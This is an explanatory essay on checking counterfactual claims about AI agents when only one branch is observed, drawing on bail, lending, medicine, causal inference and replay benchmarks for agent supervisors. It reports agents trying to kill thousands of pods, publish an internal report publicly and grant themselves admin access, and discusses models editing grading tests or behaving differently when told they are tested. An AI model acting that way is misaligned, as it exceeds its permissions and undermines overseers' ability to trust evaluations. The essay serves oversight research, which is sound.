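# Validating claims about what an AI would have done when only one branch is observed

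## Why the other branch is missing: bail, lending, medicine and AI oversight

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if events had gone differently. People who oversee AI systems often make such claims. An engineer stops an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) from deleting a directory, and reports that the deletion would have taken a customer's website offline. A tester watches a model behave well on a test and concludes that it would have behaved just as well with real users. A branch is one course that events could take from a decision point, and only one branch ever happens. Either claim may be true, but neither person observed the branch their claim describes.

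Courts, banks and hospitals had this problem long before there were AI agents to supervise. Researchers who study these institutions have terms for it, most of which also apply to AI oversight.

### Decisions that hide their own results

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know, among other things, whether the defendant will come back for the court date. Risk-scoring software tries to predict this. If the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out. If the defendant stays in jail, the court never finds out, because someone in jail cannot miss court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this situation its name. A label is the recorded outcome that a machine-learning model learns to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have one.

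More than one person can influence that earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes an American bail system in which the judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and then the defendant pays or does not. So the court's chance to learn whether a defendant would have turned up depends partly on how much money the defendant has.

Lending has the same problem, because a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company as a graduate student. Human loan officers decided on applications, and the company had repayment data for the loans they approved. The question was how well an AI system would do in their place. When the AI would have refused a loan that an officer approved, D'Amour could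 easily check whether the borrower had defaulted as the AI predicted. He had no outcome to check when the AI would have approved a loan that an officer refused, and those cases matter to a company that hopes to lend more. The same gap affects AI oversight, because anyone who wants to replace a cautious reviewer with a more permissive one needs to know what would have happened in the cases the cautious reviewer blocked, and those have no recorded outcome.

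In medicine, the missing outcome is a diagnosis. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51% of them had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women received a breast cancer diagnosis. The test results alone are consistent with all of the untested women having the disease, or none of them. Balachandar and colleagues list hiring, insurance, tax audits and wildlife protection among the other fields with the same gap.

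Doctors choose whom to test partly by how much pain a patient is in or how sick the patient looks, and databases usually don't record either. Untested patients can therefore differ from tested ones in ways the data don't show. Medical statisticians have written about the resulting errors, called verification bias, for decades. The missing results would matter much less if doctors chose whom to test at random, because the two groups would then be similar.

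A model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test can do badly on the others. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) on emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery, scoring between 0.740 and 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Patients who had never had the test had no such outcome to predict, so the researchers checked the models' risk ratings against major cardiac events over the next 30 days. On this check the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing and means that patients rated as riskier tended to have fewer events.

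The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the measure changed between the two groups. But that change alone would not easily explain a score below 0.5, and Schubert and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. Doctors order an invasive test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else, such as the symptoms or a blood test, has alarmed them. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. A model trained on those patients learns this association, which doesn't hold for everybody else.

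### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the missing branch with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a case would have under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. Suppose an agent proposes an action and a reviewer, which may be a person or a system, approves or blocks it. Let Y(approve) be the outcome if the reviewer approves, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and let Y(block) be the outcome if the reviewer blocks. Both values are defined before the reviewer decides, but we observe only the one that matches the decision.

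Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both values for the same case, so nobody can observe their difference, which is the effect of the decision. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and then takes a test. No one can see the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard program. His other example is a light switch. Most people would say they know what happens with the switch on and with it off, and they are probably right, but they are assuming that the room stays the same from one minute to the next. They would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening for no reason.

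Holland saw two ways around the problem. Scientists can argue that two cases, or one piece of equipment at two moments, are alike enough for one to stand in for the other. Or they can estimate the average effect over many cases instead of the effect in a single case, using some cases to learn about one decision and others to learn about the alternative. Both require assumptions that no one can fully test.

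Bail and lending are simpler in one way because the outcome of a refusal is known. In D'Amour's loan example, a refused loan neither defaults nor gets repaid, so only the outcome of granting the loan is in doubt. A blocked command similarly cannot do damage, but the agent can keep working after the block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. Blocking therefore has consequences of its own. The choice is also not always between two options. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, lists nine possible responses to a risky request, including warning the user, narrowing the request, asking for approval and escalating to a human. An action that could receive any of these responses has nine potential outcomes, of which only one is observed.

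D'Amour points out that the notation also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it or how, and that it does not depend on the decisions in other cases. Both assumptions are reasonable for loans to strangers. The second is less reasonable for an agent partway through a long task, because blocking its fourth command may change what it proposes as its fifth.

### What goes missing in AI oversight

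Three different things can be missing when someone makes a counterfactual claim about an AI, and it helps to keep them apart.

The closest match to bail is the effect of an action that a reviewer blocked. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before it ran many commands, and Anthropic found that they approved 97% of these prompts and rejected 3%. Since August 2026 an automated classifier has done the reviewing by default on most of the company's subscription plans. Anthropic describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company:

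- The agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs.
- After an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

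None of these ran, so every statement about the damage is counterfactual, but some are more doubtful than others. The effect of a deletion command on a running job is nearly as predictable as the effect of flipping Holland's light switch. The harm from the public report would have depended on who found it before someone took it down. An over-powerful role does nothing by itself, so any claim about its harm is a claim about a series of later events, starting with what its holder would have done.

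The same company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous, since the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. This is a sensible way to compare reviewers, and it avoids the missing branch because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous commands. Real proposals don't come already labeled as safe or dangerous.

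A fair score for a reviewer would have to count two kinds of mistake. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches another agent and may step in once before an irreversible action. Under the instructions, letting the agent make an error counts against the supervisor, and so does interfering with a run that was going to succeed. Grading the supervisor therefore requires knowing how the run would have gone without it.

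A tester faces a different unknown, which is how a model would have behaved on an input it never received. The world's reaction may not matter at all. For example, the tester may want to know whether the model would have given in if the user had pushed back, or misused a tool if the prompt had put it under more pressure. The tester's role is somewhat like the bail judge's, because the choice of prompt determines which behavior can be observed.

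Asked whether a command it proposed would have broken anything, or how it would have acted under another prompt, a language model will give a fluent answer. But the model has not observed the missing branch either, so its answer is another counterfactual claim to be checked against behavior. An answer to the second question, about what the model itself would do or would have done, is a self-prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions by asking models how they would act under different conditions and comparing their answers with the behavior it had measured.

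### A model can run again, a judge cannot

The AI cases so far resemble bail, with one large difference. An analyst can often return a model to the state it was in when it made a decision and give it a slightly different file, which is impossible with a judge. D'Amour describes this contrast in terms of backtesting, which means applying a decision system to closed cases. An analyst cannot backtest a loan officer who worked with AI advice to see how the same officer would have ruled without it. But an AI system that decides alone can be run on any old application. The analyst also usually knows exactly what information the system received, whereas the officer may have relied on an impression that never reached the file.

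Rerunning the model, however, recovers only what it would have decided, not what would have happened next. D'Amour could rerun his AI on a refused applicant and have it output "lend" every time, but there would still be no repayment record. Recovering the outcome would require copying the world as well as the model.

Agents often work inside software that can return to a saved state, so the other branch can sometimes be run too. An agent's logs hold outcomes only for the actions it took. To get the others, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and carried out every kind of action open to the agent at each, which gave them 3,115 outcomes. They ran each option once, so each result is one possible outcome, not an average. Real driving also yields only one outcome per episode. The benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models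 Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) therefore uses a simulator, which can replay the same street with the car following the same path but on a different timing.

This kind of rerun, called replay, isn't possible in a bail court. It also works less well for AI actions that reach people, because no one can reset a customer who received the wrong email or a stranger who might have downloaded the leaked report. For those actions, AI overseers, like the bank, can observe only the outcome of the choice that was made.

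### An invented data set: 1,000 agent actions

The numbers below are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 separate actions, which are split at random between two reviewers, 500 to each. Reviewer A is strict and reviewer B is lenient. An action either causes harm or doesn't, and a blocked action causes none.

| | Reviewer A (strict) | Reviewer B (lenient) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions assigned | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
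| Approved | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Approved and caused harm | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Blocked | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| *Hidden:* blocked, would have caused harm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| *Hidden:* harmful if every action had run | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If both reviewers had approved everything, 100 of the 1,000 actions would have caused harm, so the true harm rate is 10%. The rate is the same for A's actions as for B's, and we would expect the two to be close because actions are assigned to reviewers at random.

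An analyst with the agent's logs has only the first four rows. The logs show the 200 blocked actions as proposals with no outcome, like refused loans. The analyst cannot tell that A blocked 40 harmful actions and 110 harmless ones, or that B blocked 20 harmful actions and 30 harmless ones. The analyst also cannot see that the reviewers had some skill, since 60 of the 200 actions they blocked were harmful, compared with 40 of the 800 they approved.

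Because the actions were assigned at random, A and B ruled on similar batches and differed mainly in how much they let through. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their "contraction" method on such differences between human decision-makers. Real logs often lack random assignment. A company may well send its riskiest actions to its most careful reviewer, and then a difference between two reviewers' records could come from the reviewers or from the actions they were given.

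## Stating exactly what would have been different

An engineer's claim that a blocked deletion would have taken a customer's website offline is too vague to check. So is a tester's claim that a model would have behaved just as well with real users. Neither of them has told us what observation would prove the claim wrong. A checkable counterfactual claim has to name five things:

1. The decision point, where the two branches part.
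2. The one thing that changes there.
3. What stays the same.
4. The behavior or outcome to measure.
5. Whether the claim concerns a rate over many runs or this particular run.

The table rewrites both claims this way, with invented details.

| | The engineer's claim | The tester's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | "The deletion would have taken the site offline." | "It would have behaved just as well with real users." |
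| Decision point | The reviewer's ruling on the delete command | The start of each task, before the model's first word |
| What changes | The reviewer approves instead of blocking | The prompt no longer includes the line "this is a test" |
| What stays the same | The server's files, visitor traffic and backup settings | The model version, the tools, the sampling settings and the 200 tasks |
| What to measure | Whether the home page returns an error within ten minutes | Whether the model edits the tests that grade its code |
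| Rate or single run | This one command | The rate over 50 runs of each task, which should differ by less than two percentage points |

The tester's claim is now much narrower. Real use differs from a test in many ways, since real users make typos, change their minds halfway and have files they care about. A tester can compare the two settings as wholes, but then the claim has to describe both in full, and the comparison won't show which of their differences caused the AI to behave differently.

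People are most likely to disagree about what stays the same, which should be everything the change would not have affected. The number of visitors that afternoon didn't depend on the reviewer, so it stays fixed. But if an automatic backup would have restored the directory after five minutes, the unobserved branch should include that backup, even though it never ran in the observed one.

### Pearl's three levels

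The last item on the list determines what kind of evidence can settle a claim. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association questions are about patterns in existing data, such as whether the model misbehaved less often in logged sessions where a line in the prompt mentioned a test. Intervention questions are about what happens when someone changes something, such as how often the model misbehaves if testers add that line to the prompt. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already happened would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a particular session that had the line and went well would have gone badly without it.

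The first two levels can give very different answers. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents that learned to fetch a reward from one end of a T-shaped maze. During the first agent's training, a reward on the left always came with a sand floor and a reward on the right with grass. The second agent trained on every combination of floor and reward position. In mazes that kept the pairing, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers moved the reward independently of the floor, the second agent still went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was there, but the first did so only 53.6% of the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

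An experiment alone isn't enough to get from the second level to the third. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data, and that in Pearl's framework, answering a question about an individual case requires a fully specified causal model.

The kind of model Pearl has in mind is a structural causal model. It writes each quantity as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. For a language model answering a prompt, this can be as simple as:

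answer = f(prompt, noise)

The prompt and the noise together determine the model's answer. To find what a particular run would have done under another prompt, an analyst first infers which noise values could have produced the answer the model actually gave, then changes the prompt and recomputes the answer with those noise values. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction.

Rerunning the model skips the first step, because each run draws fresh noise. With enough runs, a tester learns what share of noise values leads to compliance in each setting, which settles any claim about rates. But a claim about one run depends on whether the *same* noise values lead to compliance in both settings, and the tester doesn't learn that from fresh runs.

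### What two rates imply about one run

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 30% of runs in setting A and 50% of runs in setting B. In one run in A, it did not comply. What is the chance that it would have complied if that run had been in B?

The probability that this run would have complied in B can differ from 50%, the compliance rate for all runs in B, because we know that its noise led to a refusal in A. Imagine 100 equally likely noise values. In A, 30 of them lead to compliance and 70 to refusal, and our run had one of the 70. In B, 50 of the 100 lead to compliance. To find the probability for our run, we need to know how many of those 50 are among the 70.

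Only 30 values lead to compliance in A, so at least 20 of the 50 must be among the 70, and the chance is at least 20/70, or 29%. The chance is highest if all 50 are among the 70, when it is 50/70, or 71%.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give general bounds on the chance that a run which did not comply in A would have complied in B. If *a* is the compliance rate in A and *b* the rate in B, the chance lies between (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and *b*/(1 − *a*), with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. The formula assumes that the choice of setting is independent of the noise, which is true when a tester picks the setting. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires further assumptions.

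What would have to be assumed is how the noise works. Three possible mechanisms, again counted over 100 noise values, give three different answers:

| Mechanism | Complies in both | Only in A | Only in B | In neither | Chance for this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared random number, common threshold | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 20/70 = 29% |
| Independent randomness in each setting | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 35/70 = 50% |
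| One shared random number, opposite ends | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50/70 = 71% |

In the first row, each run draws one number between 0 and 1, and the model complies in A if the number is below 0.3 and in B if it is below 0.5. The model refused in A in our run, so the number was at least 0.3. It would have complied in B only if the number was also below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2 out of 0.7, or 29%. In the second row, the model makes a separate draw for each setting, so the refusal in A carries no information about B, and the probability of compliance in B is still 50%. In the third row, a single number again determines both outcomes, but the model complies in A when it is below 0.3 and in B when it is above 0.5, so the probability is 0.5 out of 0.7, or 71%.

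All three mechanisms produce rates of exactly 30% and 50%, so a million more runs in each setting would not tell them apart.

The first row relies on monotonicity, which means that no run that would comply in A would refuse in B. This is sometimes reasonable. If B only adds a line of user pressure to A, that line may only push the model toward compliance, but it may also look suspicious and occasionally cause a refusal. Without monotonicity, a 20-point rise in compliance could mean that 20 runs in 100 switched to compliance, or that 35 did and 15 switched to refusal.

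This matters little when behavior is nearly certain. If the model complied in B 98% of the time, the same formula would give a range of 97% to 100%.

Suppose instead that a run in B complied, and someone wants to know whether setting B is to blame, meaning the run would have refused in A. Of the 50 noise values that lead to compliance in B, between 20 and 50 lead to refusal in A, so the probability that B is to blame is between 40% and 100%. Courts face the same question when they decide whether an exposure made someone ill. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, which is the point at which the lower bound passes 50%. The compliance rate in B is only two-thirds higher than in A, so the rates alone can't show that B was more likely than not to blame.

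### Holding the sampler's noise fixed

For a patient or a defendant, the noise term is a modeling device that nobody can observe. In a language model, much of the noise comes from actual random numbers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software called the sampler uses random numbers to pick one. The software could save those numbers and reuse them.

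Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that does this using the Gumbel-max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and converts it to −log(−log *u*), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds the result to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. To see what the model would have written after a change, the researchers edit the text, let the model compute new probabilities, and repeat the selection with the original random numbers.

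If the analyst changes a word in the middle of an answer and restarts from there with the same random seed, an ordinary sampler applies its first random numbers to the wrong position in the text. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random number generator at every token.

In the main example, a small open model, Llama 3 8B, wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island, finds treasure there and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model generate the rest again. When they used fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, it stayed word for word the same for a while before diverging, and Maeve gets her lost love back. Across 2,000 other prompts, with two single-word changes to each answer, reusing the original noise also gave texts closer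 to the originals than fresh noise did.

Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records, then changed each person's sex, which meant deciding what else should stay the same. In one version they held fixed every other attribute that came before income, such as occupation. In the other they let the attributes between sex and income change too. Both are legitimate counterfactuals, but for different questions, and the effects on income varied more in the second version.

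Usually nobody has saved the noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work backwards from the text, drawing noise values at random from those that would have made the model produce it. They can then ask how a given sentence would have read if the model had been modified first. In one test, they used a standard editing method to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, an older model. They then generated counterfactuals for 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome, and other details changed as well. For example, a sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used replayed noise to rewrite student work as it might have looked with a different score.

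### The answer depends on the sampler

There is a serious objection to all of this. Many samplers produce the same probabilities, and they can disagree about what would have happened.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the actual action, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. A simple sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and returns the outcome it lands on. If outcome 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. The order is an arbitrary detail of the code and doesn't change the probability of any outcome under either action.

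The first of those answers is also strange because the result switched from outcome 2 to outcome 3, even though the alternative action left outcome 2 exactly as likely and made outcome 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules this out. Under it, the result can switch to another outcome only if the alternative action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Gumbel-max sampler satisfies this condition. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so if complying were a single choice between two tokens, this sampler would give the 29% answer. But a real reply contains many tokens, and one early difference changes the probabilities of everything after it, so the two-outcome result doesn't carry over to whole replies.

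Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel-max sampler with an old model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise and the highest total wins. If a language model chooses this way, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. They admit that this is an appeal to precedent, and that later work found other samplers that also satisfy stability. Chatzi and colleagues tested both the Gumbel-max sampler and the simple line sampler on Llama 3. The line sampler's counterfactual texts were further from the originals than the Gumbel-max sampler's, but closer than texts generated with fresh noise.

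How much the objection matters depends on which sampler the system used. If a company's system used a Gumbel-max sampler and saved its state, then "this run would have complied" is a fact about that system that anyone with the files can check. If the system used some other sampler and the analyst assumes Gumbel noise afterwards, the answer rests on an assumption that no data can test. Even in the first case, the answer might change if the company switched to another sampler with the same probabilities, though no user would notice the switch. For most safety questions, a claim about rates is therefore better, because it doesn't depend on which of these samplers the company uses.

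### Comparing actions instead of words

Fixed noise can also preserve the wrong thing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A method that works on tokens raises the probability of "2" because the agent produced "2" before, which makes a cautious agent appear reckless.

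Their alternative is to carry over the meaning of the action. The analyst first chooses categories that apply in both scenes, such as cautious and courageous, and classifies the agent's actual action. The method then infers which category the agent's action would have fallen into in the new scene and selects among the actions available there, favoring those that fit that category. The analyst needs samples from the model, possibly many, but not access to its internals.

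In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT2-XL so that its biographies of men would read like biographies of women, ideally with everything else about the person unchanged. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and 4% with the abstract method. When they instead changed one word in the prompt and tracked the emotion of a Reddit-style comment, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token method and 2% with the abstract method.

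These numbers show that the method preserves the categories it was given. The experiments had no true counterfactual to compare with, so they couldn't test whether the method's counterfactuals are correct. Someone also has to choose the category. An agent that hid from the bear might have been cautious, or it might have known that people advise hiding from bears. These two explanations could predict different behavior toward a lion.

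Still, anyone who measures whether a model "complied" is already using a category like this. The fourth item in the list at the start of this section calls for one, and it is best to write the category down before looking at the results.

### Adding the environment's noise

The outcome of an agent's action depends on both the action and random noise in the world. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, the agent turns it into settings, the network runs, and the agent reports on speeds and delays. The operator then asks what the report would have said if the request had been different.

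The agent uses a Gumbel-max sampler, so its noise is recorded. The network's noise, which includes signal conditions and bursts of traffic, isn't recorded, so Farzaneh and colleagues train a neural network to infer it from the settings and the measured performance. They then run the agent on the new request with its original noise and feed the resulting settings into a network simulator, along with the inferred noise.

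An AI judge compared the resulting reports with the true counterfactual in 100 test cases. It picked the simulator-based method's report as the closest match in 92 cases, and the report from a fresh run of the real system under the new request in the other 8. The fresh run matched less often because it had new signal conditions and new traffic, so it didn't show what would have happened under the original ones.

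The researchers could know the true counterfactual only because their "real" network was itself a simulation, which they could rerun with the same random seed. Their method used a simplified version of that simulation. They also offer a calibrated variant that returns a set of possible reports and, with high confidence, limits how often none of them is adequate. But the calibration uses examples with known counterfactuals, which an operator of a physical network would not have.

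A wrong model of the environment gives wrong counterfactuals, however carefully the analyst handles the noise. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this deliberately with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They hid blood sugar and diabetes from the data, learned a model of how patients respond to treatment, and used it to design a new treatment policy. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. The new policy was actually worse than the old one. It stopped treatment in patients with dangerously low blood sugar, which was missing from the model's data. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such counterfactuals to choose which cases a doctor should review, and a doctor with the full chart could have spotted this mistake.

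### When nobody can rerun the agent

Sometimes an analyst has a single record of what an agent did and cannot run the agent again. Déletang and colleagues consider this case too. In their example, an agent enters a room through the one open gate, on the right, and picks up a red reward instead of a green one. The analyst wants to know whether it would have picked red if the left gate had been open. A simulator would let the analyst reset the episode, open the left gate and watch, but without one the analyst has to rely on what similar agents do.

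The researchers trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either kind. After it took the red reward, the probability that it preferred red was 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red through the other gate was 0.992. They conclude that such claims need a reference population, meaning a group of agents that the one in question plausibly belongs to. Without a suitable one, they write, "we cannot hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims." They add that even with one, nobody can verify the claim by experiment.

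The 0.992 probability depends heavily on the population. A third kind of agent, just as common as the other two, might take red when it enters from the right and green when it enters from the left. The observed agent would then be equally likely to be a red-lover or one of these, and the probability would drop to about 50%. An investigator with one incident log from a company's private model is in a similar position. Data on other models would help only if there were some reason to think this one behaves like them.

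## Running the missing branch

An AI system can often be started again from an earlier point, so the most direct way to check a claim about a missing branch is to run it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the system's state just before the decision point.
2. Restore that state and check that the restoration worked.
3. Change the one thing that the claim is about.
4. Let the system continue on its own, many times.
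5. Restore the same state again, change nothing, and let the system continue just as many times.
6. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

Step 5 is the control. It is worth the computing time because the original run, in which nothing was changed, showed only one of the ways things could have gone.

### Some runs recover by themselves

Suppose an agent fails a task. An analyst restores the state before step 12 and swaps in a better action, and this time the agent succeeds. The new action may have caused the success, or the agent may just have been luckier on its second try.

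Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much runs vary when nobody changes anything. They collected 536 failures from three systems in which language-model agents work together on web tasks. When they restarted the tasks from the beginning, the same failure came back only 67.97% of the time. The runs varied even though the model was at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most probable next token.

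The best method that restarts the whole task fixed only 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. The share can be much higher in other settings, as the *ReplayRCA* results below show, so an analyst has to measure it in each case.

### Restoring the state and checking it

The state includes the files and databases the agent works on and everything the agent has read so far. It also includes details like open connections and the position of each random number generator, which are easy to forget.

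Luan and colleagues restore the state by restarting the system and replaying its recorded results, rather than by loading a full saved copy. Whenever an agent calls the model or a tool, their software returns the recorded result instead of making a new call, and it stops if the call doesn't match the record. At the chosen point it switches back to live calls. This works only if the rest of the software always does the same thing when given the same results, and if someone has reset any outside state, such as a website's database. The same failure came back 80.78% of the time. Some variation is expected because everything after the chosen point is live.

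Restored copies of a run can agree with each other and still differ from the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so that model randomness couldn't cause any differences. They restored each snapshot five times, and the five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But the copies differed from the original live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

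The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so all five copies drew the same wrong random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the live run. They recommend comparing restored runs with the live run, not only with each other. Comparing final grades would not have revealed the error, because the grades agreed in every case.

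How much such a mismatch matters depends on the claim. A claim about one run needs an exact replay, which may be impossible with a model hosted on a company's servers, while a claim about a rate needs only restored runs that vary in the same way as live ones. Even then, five copies that share the same tool failures are closer to one sample than to five. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, notes that averaging more samples reduces noise but generally can't remove a systematic shift, such as a consistent error in the restoration.

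### ReplayRCA: can one action rescue a failed run?

*ReplayRCA*, published in October 2026, is a careful example of the whole procedure. It covers unintentional mistakes rather than sabotage. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust inventory. Their mistakes include overlooking a memo and applying an outdated policy. A program checks the final records against the correct ones, so no one has to judge whether a run succeeded.

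After a failure, another model reads the whole run and picks one step and one replacement action. The researchers rebuild the state before that step by re-executing every recorded action, and they check that every result matches the original byte for byte. They then execute the replacement and let the same agent continue five times. For the control, they execute the agent's original action at the same step and let it continue five more times. The score, which they call causal repair, is

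causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The researchers also remove or shorten free text in the replacement, so that the diagnosing model can't use it to pass the agent instructions about what to do next.

A failed run of 44 steps shows what the control adds. The run ended with an email to a customer that the checker rejected. Nine of the 13 models tested chose to replace the email at step 43. With seven of the replacements, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five in the control, a causal repair of +80 points. With the other two, it succeeded four times out of five. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, but it succeeded three times out of five in the control, where the refund was left unchanged. Without the control, the researchers would have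 seen only that this correction didn't help, and missed that it probably did harm.

To select test cases, the researchers started with 792 first attempts by agents at tasks. Of these, 124 ended in a clean failure, meaning that the agent finished but got the task wrong. In each of those cases, the agent tried the task twice more, and in 78 of them it failed at least two of its three attempts. Those 78 failures and 65 successful runs made up 143 candidates. The researchers replayed each candidate five times from just before its first irreversible action, without changing anything. They kept a failed run if at most one replay succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. That left 103 runs, 62 failures and 41 successes.

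In these replays, the 62 failed runs succeeded only 3.5% of the time, but replaying the agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps of the same runs led to success 27.7% of the time. This is probably because a random step can come before the first irreversible action, which leaves the agent more decisions to make again. A low success rate in one set of replays therefore doesn't justify skipping the control in later ones, and the control has to start at the same step as the change.

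### What the scores support

The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of +51.3 points (95% interval, +40 to +63), and the lowest-ranked, Claude Haiku 5.5, had +32.3. A single action can therefore rescue many of these runs, far more than would recover by chance.

It is much less certain which model is best at finding that action. None of the 78 pairwise differences among the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers split the 62 failures into random halves and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort. At its highest effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

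The researchers estimate that they would need about 84 failures to reliably separate two models whose scores are 10 points apart. Running more continuations per failure would hardly help, since using four instead of five changed a model's score by only 0.8 points on average.

Running the branch gives different answers from reading about it. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by causal repair, but would have ranked first if the researchers had scored each model by how often it picked the step that most other models picked. A successful repair supports the claim that an action would have rescued the run, but doesn't show that the original step caused the failure. For example, an agent that skips the policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40 might be rescued at either step.

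Four of the models also supervised the same 62 runs live, without knowing which would fail. For three of them, the live scores were not detectably different from their scores after the fact. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped from +45.2 to +30.6. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. A company choosing a live reviewer should test it live, because a model that explains failures well may be worse at preventing them.

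### Keeping only stable runs

Exactly half of the 124 clean failures made it into the final set. The agent often avoided the rest on another try. Dropping them makes sense for a benchmark, because it's hard to measure the effect of a correction on a run that might have succeeded anyway. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how computer-using agents recover from errors, similarly keeps only action sequences that succeed in every one of several identical replays.

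This method produces a narrower result. *ReplayRCA* measures how well models repair mistakes that an agent makes consistently, and 41 of its 62 failures came from one small model. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts, they found three that met the two-out-of-three rule. On replay, these succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none could be kept as consistent failures.

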